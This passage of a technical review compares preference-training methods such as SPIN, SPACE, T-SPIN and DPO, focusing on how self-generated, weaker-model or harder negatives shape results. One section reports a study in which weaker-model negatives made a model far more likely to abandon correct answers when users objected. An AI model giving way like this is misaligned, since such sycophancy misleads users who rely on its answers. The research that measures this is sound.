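| Base model | 48.42 | 37.68 | 48.42 | 37.68 |
| Round 1 | 48.51 | 38.29 | 50.18 | 41.32 |
| Round 2 | 47.82 | 32.85 | 51.48 | 45.41 |
| Round 3 | 49.33 | 40.26 | 51.83 | 45.55 |
| Round 4 | 48.61 | 34.87 | 52.03 | 45.84 |
| Round 5 | 48.57 | 34.70 | 52.43 | 46.02 |

SPIN's average score peaks in round 3 and then declines, which *SPACE* attributes to the vanishing gap between the model's samples and the data. The rest of the curve doesn't fit that explanation well. The average falls in round 2, after the model has gained only 0.09 points and its samples can hardly have caught up with the data, and then makes its largest gain in round 3. Most of the later decline comes from GSM8K. On the other nine benchmarks, SPIN averages 50.34 in round 3 and 50.11 in round 5, compared with 49.61 for the base model.

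The shape of the curve also changes from run to run. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports SPIN on the same model with the same number of UltraChat examples, but the GSM8K score after round 2 is 39.67 instead of 32.85, a difference of nearly seven points on a test whose standard error is about 1.3. The averages, over a slightly different set of ten benchmarks, are 42.60, 42.52, 42.30, 41.30 and 42.32, against 42.51 for the base model. This run has no peak at round 3, and its lowest average comes in round 4. The only result common to both runs is that SPIN's final score is close to the pretrained model's.

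The evidence for this objection is stronger when SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT, as it was designed to. When *SPACE* tests SPIN from the same SFT model that Chen and colleagues used, the score rises from 44.88 to 46.69, 47.53 and 48.25, then falls to 47.78 and 47.26. A closing gap would produce this pattern.

But Chen and colleagues' own scores from this starting point kept rising for all four rounds. They used a lower learning rate and a higher λ in later rounds, and they kept the previous round's samples in the training set. The later tests may have lacked these precautions. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* describes 50,000 generated responses in every round, which leaves no room for older ones, and neither of the later papers mentions a lower learning rate or a higher λ for SPIN's later rounds. The decline may therefore come from how the later tests ran SPIN.

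### Whether the samples had caught up

A more direct test is to compare the samples with the chosen responses. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) did this for SPIN on the same SFT model in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rated about 30% of the samples in each round as good as the chosen response or better. That is a large share of false negatives, but it would have risen from round to round if the model's samples had been catching up with the chosen responses, and it did not.

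Yang and colleagues also compared the log probabilities that the model assigns to its own samples and to the chosen responses. After the first round, the distribution of the samples' log probabilities barely changed from one round to the next and stayed well away from that of the chosen responses. The two would have coincided if the samples and the chosen responses had come from one distribution, so SPIN had stalled while the model's samples still differed from the chosen responses.

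Their explanation is nearly the opposite of the vanishing gap. They argue that the margin between chosen responses and samples starts too wide, so the loss is small and the gradient is weak. This cannot be right for the loss as they write it, because every margin is zero at the start of the round, however far apart the raw probabilities are. Their measurements are still good evidence against a closing gap, but they do not show why SPIN stalled.

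DNPO, the method they propose, changes the starting margins by adding trainable noise to the reference model's logits for the negatives. The noise is trained to narrow the margin while the model is trained to widen it, which makes the pairs harder without changing the text of the negatives. If the noise lowers a negative's log probability under the reference by 20, then at λ = 0.1 the pair starts with a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

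DNPO also deals with the false negatives. Before each round, a stronger model scores both responses, and the better one becomes the chosen response. In one example, the prompt asks for a review of a newly bought item of clothing. The dataset's response is a refusal that cites being unable to buy clothes, while the model's own sample is a detailed review of a blouse. Plain SPIN would have trained the model to prefer the refusal. When GPT-4 compared DNPO's responses with the baseline's, DNPO's win rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. However, DNPO needs an outside model to score the responses, which SPIN was meant to avoid.

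The two papers that make the objection contain similar evidence. In *SPACE*, the reward margin between real and generated responses widens during SPIN's first round, although both rewards fall. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, the chosen responses have higher raw log probabilities than the samples in round 1 and lower ones in rounds 2 and 3, so the gap changes sign instead of settling at zero.

The paper attributes the reversal to the reference model. SPIN rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference, but the model generates text according to the probabilities themselves. In nearly half of the round 2 examples, the chosen response had the higher reward but the lower probability. This is a reasonable criticism of SPIN, but it is separate from the claim that the training signal disappears.

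### Scoring each response separately

SPACE judges each response separately using noise contrastive estimation, which learns a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial "noise" whose distribution is known. To do this perfectly, the classifier must estimate how much more probable each item is under the data distribution than under the noise distribution. Multiplying this ratio by the known noise distribution gives the data distribution.

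Here the noise is the previous round's model, P_t, and each response has the reward r(u) = log [ P(u | x) / P_t(u | x) ]. With one generated response for every real one, the classifier's probability that u is real is σ(r(u)), and the loss is

L = −log σ( r(y) ) − log σ( −r(y′) )

SPACE pushes the chosen response up with weight σ(−r(y)) and the sample down with weight σ(r(y′)). If both rewards fall to −2, SPIN's margin is zero and it pushes equally hard on both responses. SPACE pushes the chosen response up with weight 0.88 and the sample down with weight only 0.12, which works against a decline in both rewards.

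When the two responses are identical, SPACE's loss still varies with r. It is 1.39 at r = 0 and 2.25 at r = 2 or −2, so it discourages any change in that text's probability. But its gradient at r = 0 is zero, as SPIN's is, so the model learns nothing new from an identical pair under either loss.

*SPACE* proves that the ideal result of each round is the data distribution, and that a model which has reached this distribution stays there. SPIN already has the second property, and has the first when λ = 1. SPACE in effect fixes λ at 1, because its reward has no scaling constant. This also makes the gradient updates shrink sooner. In SPACE, a chosen response's gradient weight is under 0.01 once its log probability has risen by 5, whereas SPIN at λ = 0.1 reaches that weight only after the log-probability gap between the chosen and generated responses has widened by 50. This may account for some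 of SPACE's steadiness.

SPACE clearly scores better than SPIN on Mistral-7B, but its lead appears too early to fit the vanishing-gap explanation. SPACE is already 1.67 points ahead after round 1, when both methods had used samples only from the same pretrained model and the gap had not had time to close. The lead is 3.66 points after round 2 and only 3.86 after three more rounds.

When training starts from the SFT model, SPACE's lead over SPIN shrinks from 0.73 points in round 1 to 0.21 in round 3, then grows to 1.74 as SPIN declines. This pattern is closer to what the objection predicts. At its best, SPIN was almost level with SPACE.

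### Keeping the first model's samples

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds an easier comparison. Before training, the starting model writes a response y₀ to every prompt, and these stay in the training set throughout. Each example then has three responses: y from the data, y′ from the latest model and y₀ from the first one. With the paper's default settings, the loss is

L = −log σ( log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x) ) − 0.1 × log σ( log P(y′ | x) − log P(y₀ | x) )

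The second term raises the probability of the latest sample, y′, relative to the first model's response, y₀. If y and y′ become indistinguishable, the model can still learn from the difference between y′ and y₀. In round 1, y′ and y₀ come from the same model, so the paper leaves this term out.

T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so its margins are differences in raw log probability. For whole responses, these differences can reach tens of units, so the weight on a pair is close to one while the chosen response is clearly less probable than the sample and close to zero once it is clearly more probable. This corrects the reversal that the paper found under SPIN, and the chosen responses stay more probable than the samples in all three rounds the paper tracks.

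The drawback is that SPIN's theorem no longer applies. Suppose the model's distribution already matches the data. By the same swapping argument as before, the first term is lowest when every response has the same probability, which is not true of any useful model. T-SPIN would therefore push this model away from the data, although in practice a model may never match the data closely enough for this to matter.

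The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks for the SFT model, which starts at 38.56. The middle column shows T-SPIN without its second term.

| Stage | SPIN | T-SPIN without y₀ | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| Round 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| Round 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| Round 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| Round 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

The benefit of y₀ in T-SPIN is largest in round 2, at 3.11 points, and is 1.68 points in round 5. If T-SPIN worked by replacing a signal that fades as the model improves, this benefit should grow from round to round. Without y₀, the average still doesn't decline after round 2, even though the only comparison left is the one that supposedly vanishes. Dropping the reference model may be enough to prevent SPIN's late decline.

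The first model's samples do help, but almost nine-tenths of the 3.11-point gain comes from two tests, GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval also inflates T-SPIN's overall gain, because the SFT model started at only 2.76 on it, compared with 23.63 for the pretrained Mistral-7B it came from. T-SPIN raised the score to 31.08 by round 5, which accounts for more than half of its total improvement. Some of that gain is probably the recovery of an ability that SFT had damaged.

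On the pretrained Mistral-7B, T-SPIN's score rose from 42.71 in round 1 to 45.02 in round 5, without falling in any round. SFT on all 200,000 UltraChat examples scored 44.17, which T-SPIN passed in round 4 with a quarter of the data. With a suitable loss, a model can therefore keep learning from its own samples for at least five rounds.

### Old samples and fresh ones

Negatives can also become less useful because the model has moved away from them. *SPACE* tests this by training Mistral-7B for extra passes on the samples from round 1 and comparing this with a second round of two passes on new samples. The extra passes helped a little at first, but the scores levelled off below those of the second round. Chen and colleagues had found the same for SPIN. This is expected, because these losses give a negative little weight once the model has learned to avoid it.

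In this test the old negatives stopped being useful for training because the gap had grown wide, which is the reverse of the vanishing-gap argument. Fresh samples also take fairly little time to generate. On eight H100 GPUs, generating 50,000 responses took 0.83 hours per round, compared with 3.20 hours for training. DFT avoids this repeated generation by drawing all its negatives before training starts, but those negatives grow easier as the model changes.

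However, a new round resets the reference model, and with it every margin, as well as replacing the samples. Some of the gain may therefore come from the reset rather than the new samples. Neither paper reports a run that resets the reference model but keeps the old negatives, which would separate the two effects.

An earlier study suggests that fresh samples alone are not enough. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, reported SPIN's instability within months of its release. They noticed that SPIN's official code draws half its negatives from each of the last two models, whereas the formal algorithm uses only the latest one. To test whether this mattered, they trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for three rounds with and without the older samples. Both versions were also weakly regularised towards the base model, whose probabilities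 entered the reference with an exponent of 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the previous round's model.

With a mix of samples from the latest and older models, the average over six benchmarks rose from 46.65 in round 1 to 47.19 in round 2 and 47.60 in round 3. With only the latest samples, it stayed almost flat, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. In round 1 there were no older models to draw on, so the two versions should have been equivalent. Their differences in that round, 0.02 points on the average and 1.13 on GSM8K, give a rough idea of the noise. By round 3 the differences were 0.91 and 3.11, so the benefit of mixing is probably real, at least for this model.

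Alami and colleagues also drew negatives equally from all past models, a strategy known in game theory as fictitious play, and saw further gains in some categories of MT-Bench. Older samples are easier on average because weaker models wrote them, so difficulty can't explain their value. They probably help by keeping old mistakes from returning. If the training set contains only the latest samples, no negative discourages the mistakes of earlier rounds, and an update that fixes a new mistake can bring an old one back.

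## The view that the good response matters more than the bad one

The first two views differ on how long a model's own samples stay useful as negatives. A third view is that the choice of negatives matters little, because the result depends mostly on the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the negatives are clearly worse than the chosen responses, making them even worse adds little.

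### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model trained with SFT but not on preferences. They gathered five responses to each prompt and ranked them by a reward model's scores. One series of DPO runs kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the negative, while another kept the worst response as the negative and varied the chosen one. The table gives the results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test that measures how often a judge model picks the trained model's replies over a fixed competitor's, with a correction for length.

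| Chosen | Negative | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
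| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen responses raised the score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the negatives changed it by at most 2.9, even though the negatives varied more in average reward (a range of 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen responses). Per point of reward, the chosen responses had about five times the effect.

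The contrast is much smaller on the other tests. GSM8K scores vary by 1.8 points whether the quality of the good or the bad responses changes, and the two ranges are nearly equal on IFEval. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend with the quality of the negatives, and there is none on their smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts. But on the UltraFeedback dataset, scores for AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all fall at every step as the negatives improve.

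Improving the chosen response while the negative stays the same also widens the gap between them. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback:

| Average reward of chosen responses | Average gap to negatives | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
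| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Results improve with the quality of the chosen responses, while the dataset with the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses ranks only third. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. With roughly equal gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. This is good evidence about chat quality as scored by a judge model. It may overstate how much the chosen responses matter for other abilities, because a reward model and a chat judge are likely to give high scores to the same kind of reply.

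### What DPO aims at

Pan and colleagues support the claim with a formula for the model that would minimise the DPO loss. Suppose that for one prompt the chosen responses come from a distribution P_chosen and the negatives, independently, from P_neg. Take any two responses, a and b. The pair with a chosen and b rejected turns up with probability P_chosen(a) × P_neg(b), and the reverse pair with probability P_chosen(b) × P_neg(a). The logistic loss on these two pairs is lowest when σ(margin) equals the first pair's share of the total, which means that

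r(a) − r(b) = log [ P_chosen(a) / P_neg(a) ] − log [ P_chosen(b) / P_neg(b) ]

The reward r(y) = log [ P_chosen(y) / P_neg(y) ] satisfies this for every pair at once. In DPO, r(y) is also β log [ P(y) / P_ref(y) ], so the ideal model is

P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × [ P_chosen(y | x) / P_neg(y | x) ]^(1/β)

SPIN's formula is the special case where the negatives come from the reference model. At β = 1, P_ref then cancels, so the ideal model is P_chosen.

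Suppose there are only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and they make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the chosen responses. With negatives from the reference model, the ratios are 3, 0.6 and 0.33. At β = 1, multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again. At β = 0.5, the ratios are squared first, and the result after rescaling is about 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues used, A gets almost all the probability, though real training stops well short of that.

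Suppose β is still 1 and the chosen responses are the same, but the negatives come from a source that produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The ideal model's probabilities become about 0.44, 0.55 and 0.01. It now gives B a higher probability than A, although A appears twice as often among the chosen responses. The formula therefore gives the negatives as much influence over the ideal model as the chosen responses.

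Pan and colleagues point out that two sets of negatives can lead to similar models if they differ only among responses that are rarely chosen, because the ratio for those responses is small in either case. But real negatives may also differ among plausible responses, as in the example. Whether they differ enough to matter is an empirical question.

The formula doesn't prevent a model from doing much better than its chosen responses either, though Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect this. At β = 0.5, the ideal model gives A 89% of the time, even though only 60% of the chosen responses were A.

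Real datasets rarely determine this ideal model, because most have one pair per prompt. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking DPO* that the negative dominates training, because DPO can lower its loss on a pair by reducing only the negative's probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the negative 0.1, halving the negative's probability widens the gap in log probability as much as doubling the chosen response's, but requires a change of only 0.05 rather than 0.4. This argument is about how the loss acts on a given pair, so better chosen responses could still raise scores more.

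Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reverse the problem and ask which negatives would lead DPO to a given target model, P*. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, since developers commonly fine-tune it on those responses first. Their answer is

P_neg(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × [ P_ref(y) / P*(y) ]^β

Setting P_chosen equal to P_ref in the formula above and solving for P_neg gives the same result. If the target probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best negatives at β = 1 have probabilities of about 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50. At β = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.17, 0.51 and 0.32, so the best negatives are only slightly worse than the reference model's own output.

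A developer cannot use this formula directly, because it requires knowing the model that training is meant to produce. But it shows that negatives can account for the whole improvement, since the chosen responses here are no better than what the model already writes. A model learns nothing from DPO when the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution, so either the chosen responses must be better than the model's ordinary output or the negatives must be worse.

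### Negatives from a weaker model

A simple way to get worse negatives is to have a weaker model write them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that DPO learns from the difference in quality between two responses, so it can improve a model even when neither response is as good as the model's own.

Their simplest test measures the number of bold headings per response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 5.9 before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. DPO that preferred two headings to three lowered it to 1.1, and when both responses had three, the number barely changed. For this stylistic trait at least, DPO can make the trait far more frequent than it is in the chosen responses.

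The effect on general ability was smaller but still considerable. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used, to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model itself scores only 57.5. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and judgments from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. Training the model to prefer responses from the 1.5B model, which scores only 45.8, to ones from a 0.5B model still raised it to 59.3.

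No judge checked the small models' responses. When GPT-4o later compared the 3B and 1.5B models' responses, it disagreed with the size-based ranking on about a fifth of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9, so the ranking errors did no visible harm overall.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. If two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the true direction, the difference between them has a component of 0.2 along it. A student with a cosine of 0.8 can improve by learning from that difference unless the teachers' errors reinforce its own, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions.

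Geng and colleagues also made 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes. Performance improved as the gap in quality grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that worse negatives eventually stop helping. But the quality of the chosen responses also stopped mattering much once the model that wrote them was as good as the one being trained. However, training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before. The probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

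The AlpacaEval 2 results from Geng and colleagues and from Pan and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a ceiling. Geng and colleagues raised Tülu from 12.2 to 36.1 with pairs that prefer a 3B model's response to a 1.5B model's. Pan and colleagues raised it from 12.7 to 36.5 with the best responses they could find. The comparison is loose, because Geng and colleagues used more prompts and different settings.

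*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the same idea at a larger scale. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B had begun to make the model worse, but pairing Qwen3-32B's responses with ones from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, produced useful data for DPO. In the 7B reasoning model, DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 57.6 to 62.7, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1. Scores on IFEval and MATH each fell by two points.

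The recipe needed adjusting for *Instella-MoE*, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs at first left the model less accurate than SFT had. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load across subnetworks, DPO improved the model's responses while preserving its reasoning.

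A weaker model also differs from a stronger one in ways that nobody meant to teach. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They trained the 7B Olmo 3 model with Qwen3-32B as the source of chosen responses and changed only the source of the negatives:

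| Source of negatives | Gives up a correct answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1% | 57.7% |

The choice of negatives more than doubled the rate at which the model gave way, although it appeared to matter little on MMLU. Qwen3-32B gives way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, so the trained model gave way far more often than the source of its chosen responses. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced a rate of 21.3%.

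The ideal-model formula suggests that this happens because DPO amplifies whatever the chosen source does more often than the negative source. Across many pairs of models, the log ratio of the two sources' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. An AI judge found almost equal agreement with the user in the chosen and rejected responses, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem.

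Self-generated negatives might avoid this side effect, because the log ratio between the rates for Qwen3-32B and the Olmo model before DPO is only about 0.08, compared with 3.1 for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues did not test the combination of Qwen3-32B and the Olmo model.

### The model's own samples or other people's text

People can also write the negatives. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, trained a model to write book reviews in the style of particular Amazon users. As negatives they used either other users' real reviews or text generated by a language model. ROUGE-1 and METEOR both measure how much of the wording matches the user's real review, but METEOR tolerates more variation.

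| Method | ROUGE-1, real | ROUGE-1, generated | METEOR, real | METEOR, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.314 |
| CoPE | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.311 |
| DICE | 0.302 | 0.339 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| UG | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.339 | 0.301 |
| EG-UG | 0.375 | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.299 |

Training with generated negatives gives higher ROUGE-1 scores than training with real ones for every method except plain DPO, but lower METEOR scores for every method except CoPE. Jin, Zhu and colleagues conclude that generated negatives can replace real ones under UG and EG-UG, the two methods they propose, although real negatives give higher METEOR scores under both.

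Plain DPO is the only method here that takes one random sample from the base model as its negative. The others choose negatives from a pool of generated candidates, using the model's probabilities or overlap with the user's text. On three other writing tasks, plain DPO scored well below SFT. In abstract writing, for example, its ROUGE-1 was 0.249, compared with 0.367 for SFT. How the negative is selected may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

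The argument for training on a model's own samples predates this debate. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues made it in the title of a 2024 paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, where "on-policy" means sampled from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues provide evidence on both sides.

One paper proves that if the negatives always come from the current model and β is small, DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because the negatives are constantly resampled, the downward pushes on their probabilities keep cancelling out, as they do at the start of each SPIN round. In the paper's test on UltraFeedback, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8. The two differed by less than a point on each of the other four benchmarks.

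Pan and colleagues take this as further proof that the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones. But their first experiment used the same chosen responses with the worst available negatives, and it scored about three points higher than the own-sample run on MMLU and IFEval and four points higher on TruthfulQA. The source of the negatives therefore did affect the results on those tests.

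Using fewer of the model's own samples worked better. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward. They then compared it with the existing chosen response, using the higher-scoring of the two as the chosen response and the other as the negative. With high-quality chosen responses, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, though the TruthfulQA score fell by two points. Doing this for 20% of the prompts gave no further gain.

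With poorer chosen responses, the reported gain from using the model's own samples was 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The true gain may be 1.0, because the baseline's scores match those of a run with a lower grade of chosen response. The model's own samples therefore helped most when the chosen responses were good, which fits Pan and colleagues' main claim.

Yet the 4.9-point gain is larger than any they got by changing the quality of the existing negatives. Some of the gain may come from prompts where the model's sample became the chosen response. A reward model had also picked each sample as the best of eight and decided whether it would be the chosen or the rejected response, so the result supports using the model's own samples after they have passed a check. SPIN and DFT don't include such a check.

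## How hard a bad response should be

Checking a model's samples also lets a developer choose how bad the negatives should be. Two papers from February 2025 tested that choice and seem to disagree. Jin and colleagues found that each increase in the difficulty of the negatives produced a better model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) got its best results from negatives well below the model's average quality.

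### From off-topic answers to plausible mistakes

Jin and colleagues ran their test on Mathstral-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They used problems from the GSM8K training set, took a correct answer as the chosen response and ran three rounds of DPO. Only the source of the negatives changed, following their ranking from easiest to hardest:

1. a response to an unrelated UltraFeedback prompt;
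2. a response to a different GSM8K problem;
3. a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at T = 1;
4. a wrong answer to the right problem, sampled at T = 0.7.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose at each step from the first kind to the fourth. This makes sense because the first two kinds teach the model to address the question, which Mathstral already does. With those kinds, the model's own mistakes are neither chosen nor rejected responses, so training lowers their probability only indirectly. The last two kinds are mistakes the model makes itself, and at T = 0.7 they tend to be the ones it makes most often.

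The test covers one model and one kind of problem. Because GSM8K problems have known answers, Jin and colleagues could make sure that the last two kinds of negative were wrong. Most uses of self-generated negatives don't allow this check.

The test is part of a larger method, LARPO, whose design is based on how text retrievers are trained. In each round, the current model writes ten responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. The new responses join those from earlier rounds, and the model trains on the ranking. LARPO has three losses. The contrastive loss compares the top response with the bottom three, while the other two losses use the top two and the bottom two. LambdaRank sums a DPO-style loss over pairs from the ranked list, and ListMLE trains the model to pick the best response from the list, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

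On AlpacaEval 2, LARPO raised the score of a Mistral-7B model already trained with SFT from 8.4 to between 31.1 and 34.9, depending on the loss. Repeated rounds of DPO with the same reward model reached 18.9. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, LARPO scored between 29.7 and 32.9, about the same as SimPO's 32.1. These scores are weak evidence about difficulty, because LARPO drew ten responses per prompt and the repeated DPO drew only two. The four-way test is better evidence because it kept the loss fixed.

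### Two standard deviations below the mean

A common recipe is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model and train on the best against the worst. Xiao and colleagues began by showing that taking more samples can make the resulting model worse, even though it should give a better chosen response. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 45.2 with five samples per prompt to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

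To find out which pairs of responses work best for training, one study sampled 200 responses per prompt at T = 0.8 and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. It then picked seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ + 2σ, μ + σ, μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs, so the study built a dataset for each pair and trained each of four models on every dataset. Pairing the responses closest to μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ worked best in most cases.

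A repeat with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8 before training, shows the pattern:

| Negative | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |

The scores fall sharply at both ends but vary little from μ to μ − 2σ. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. The results are therefore good evidence for avoiding both extremes but weak evidence for choosing μ − 2σ in particular. The comparison of pairs also used only this chat test.

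Sampling hundreds of responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Xiao and colleagues propose using the worst of five random samples as the negative and the best of as many samples as the developer can generate as the chosen response. Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The target of μ − 2σ is then 40, and only about five responses in 200 score lower than that. A developer who draws five responses with scores of 55, 71, 48, 63 and 58 would use the one that scored 48 as the negative.

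That example is typical, because the worst of five draws averages 48.4, or 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. It scores under 40 only about 11% of the time, and getting the average down to 40 would take about 27 draws. The shortcut misses its stated target, but it probably works because its average falls in the part of the table where results change little. With the worst of five as the negative, raising the number of candidates for the chosen response from five to 200 improved all four models, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200.

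It is less clear why the very worst response makes a poor negative. Of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked, the one that paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss, but it produced a worse model than more moderate pairs did. They interpret this as overfitting and argue that a wide gap in reward saturates the DPO loss. However, their derivation puts the reward model's scores into that loss, and DPO never uses those scores. A more likely explanation is that the worst of several hundred responses is often garbled, cut short or off topic. The model can then tell the two responses apart by crude features, and learns little about what makes an ordinary response better.

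### How both results can hold

Jin and colleagues measure hardness by the kind of error, from irrelevant text to plausible mistakes, while Xiao and colleagues measure it by reward. Xiao and colleagues' candidates are all the model's own responses to the right prompt, so most of them, including fairly poor ones, resemble the harder negatives on Jin and colleagues' scale. That scale doesn't include responses that are nearly as good as the chosen one, because a plausible but wrong answer to a mathematics problem is still wrong.

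Together, the results favour a negative that the model could easily have written and that is clearly worse than the chosen response. LARPO follows this rule when answers can't be checked simply. If rewards are normally distributed, the bottom three of ten responses average about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, close to the expected reward of the worst of five. Pan and colleagues' results also fit this rule, because AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as the negatives came closer in quality to the chosen responses.

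### When the chosen response loses probability

Pairs of nearly equal responses helped least in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, but they did not make the model worse than it was before training. Under other conditions, similar pairs have seriously harmed models. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable even as the training loss falls. Like SPIN and SimPO, DPO can widen the gap between the two responses while both become less probable, and some third response then becomes more probable.

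Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and call for a single-token answer. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained.

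The mechanism has four steps:

1. Before each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the vector h. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector W of its own, and its logit is the dot product of W and h.
2. DPO moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(negative).
3. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, in proportion to the dot product of its vector with that difference.
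4. If the chosen token and the negative have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token, and an unrelated token may match it better.

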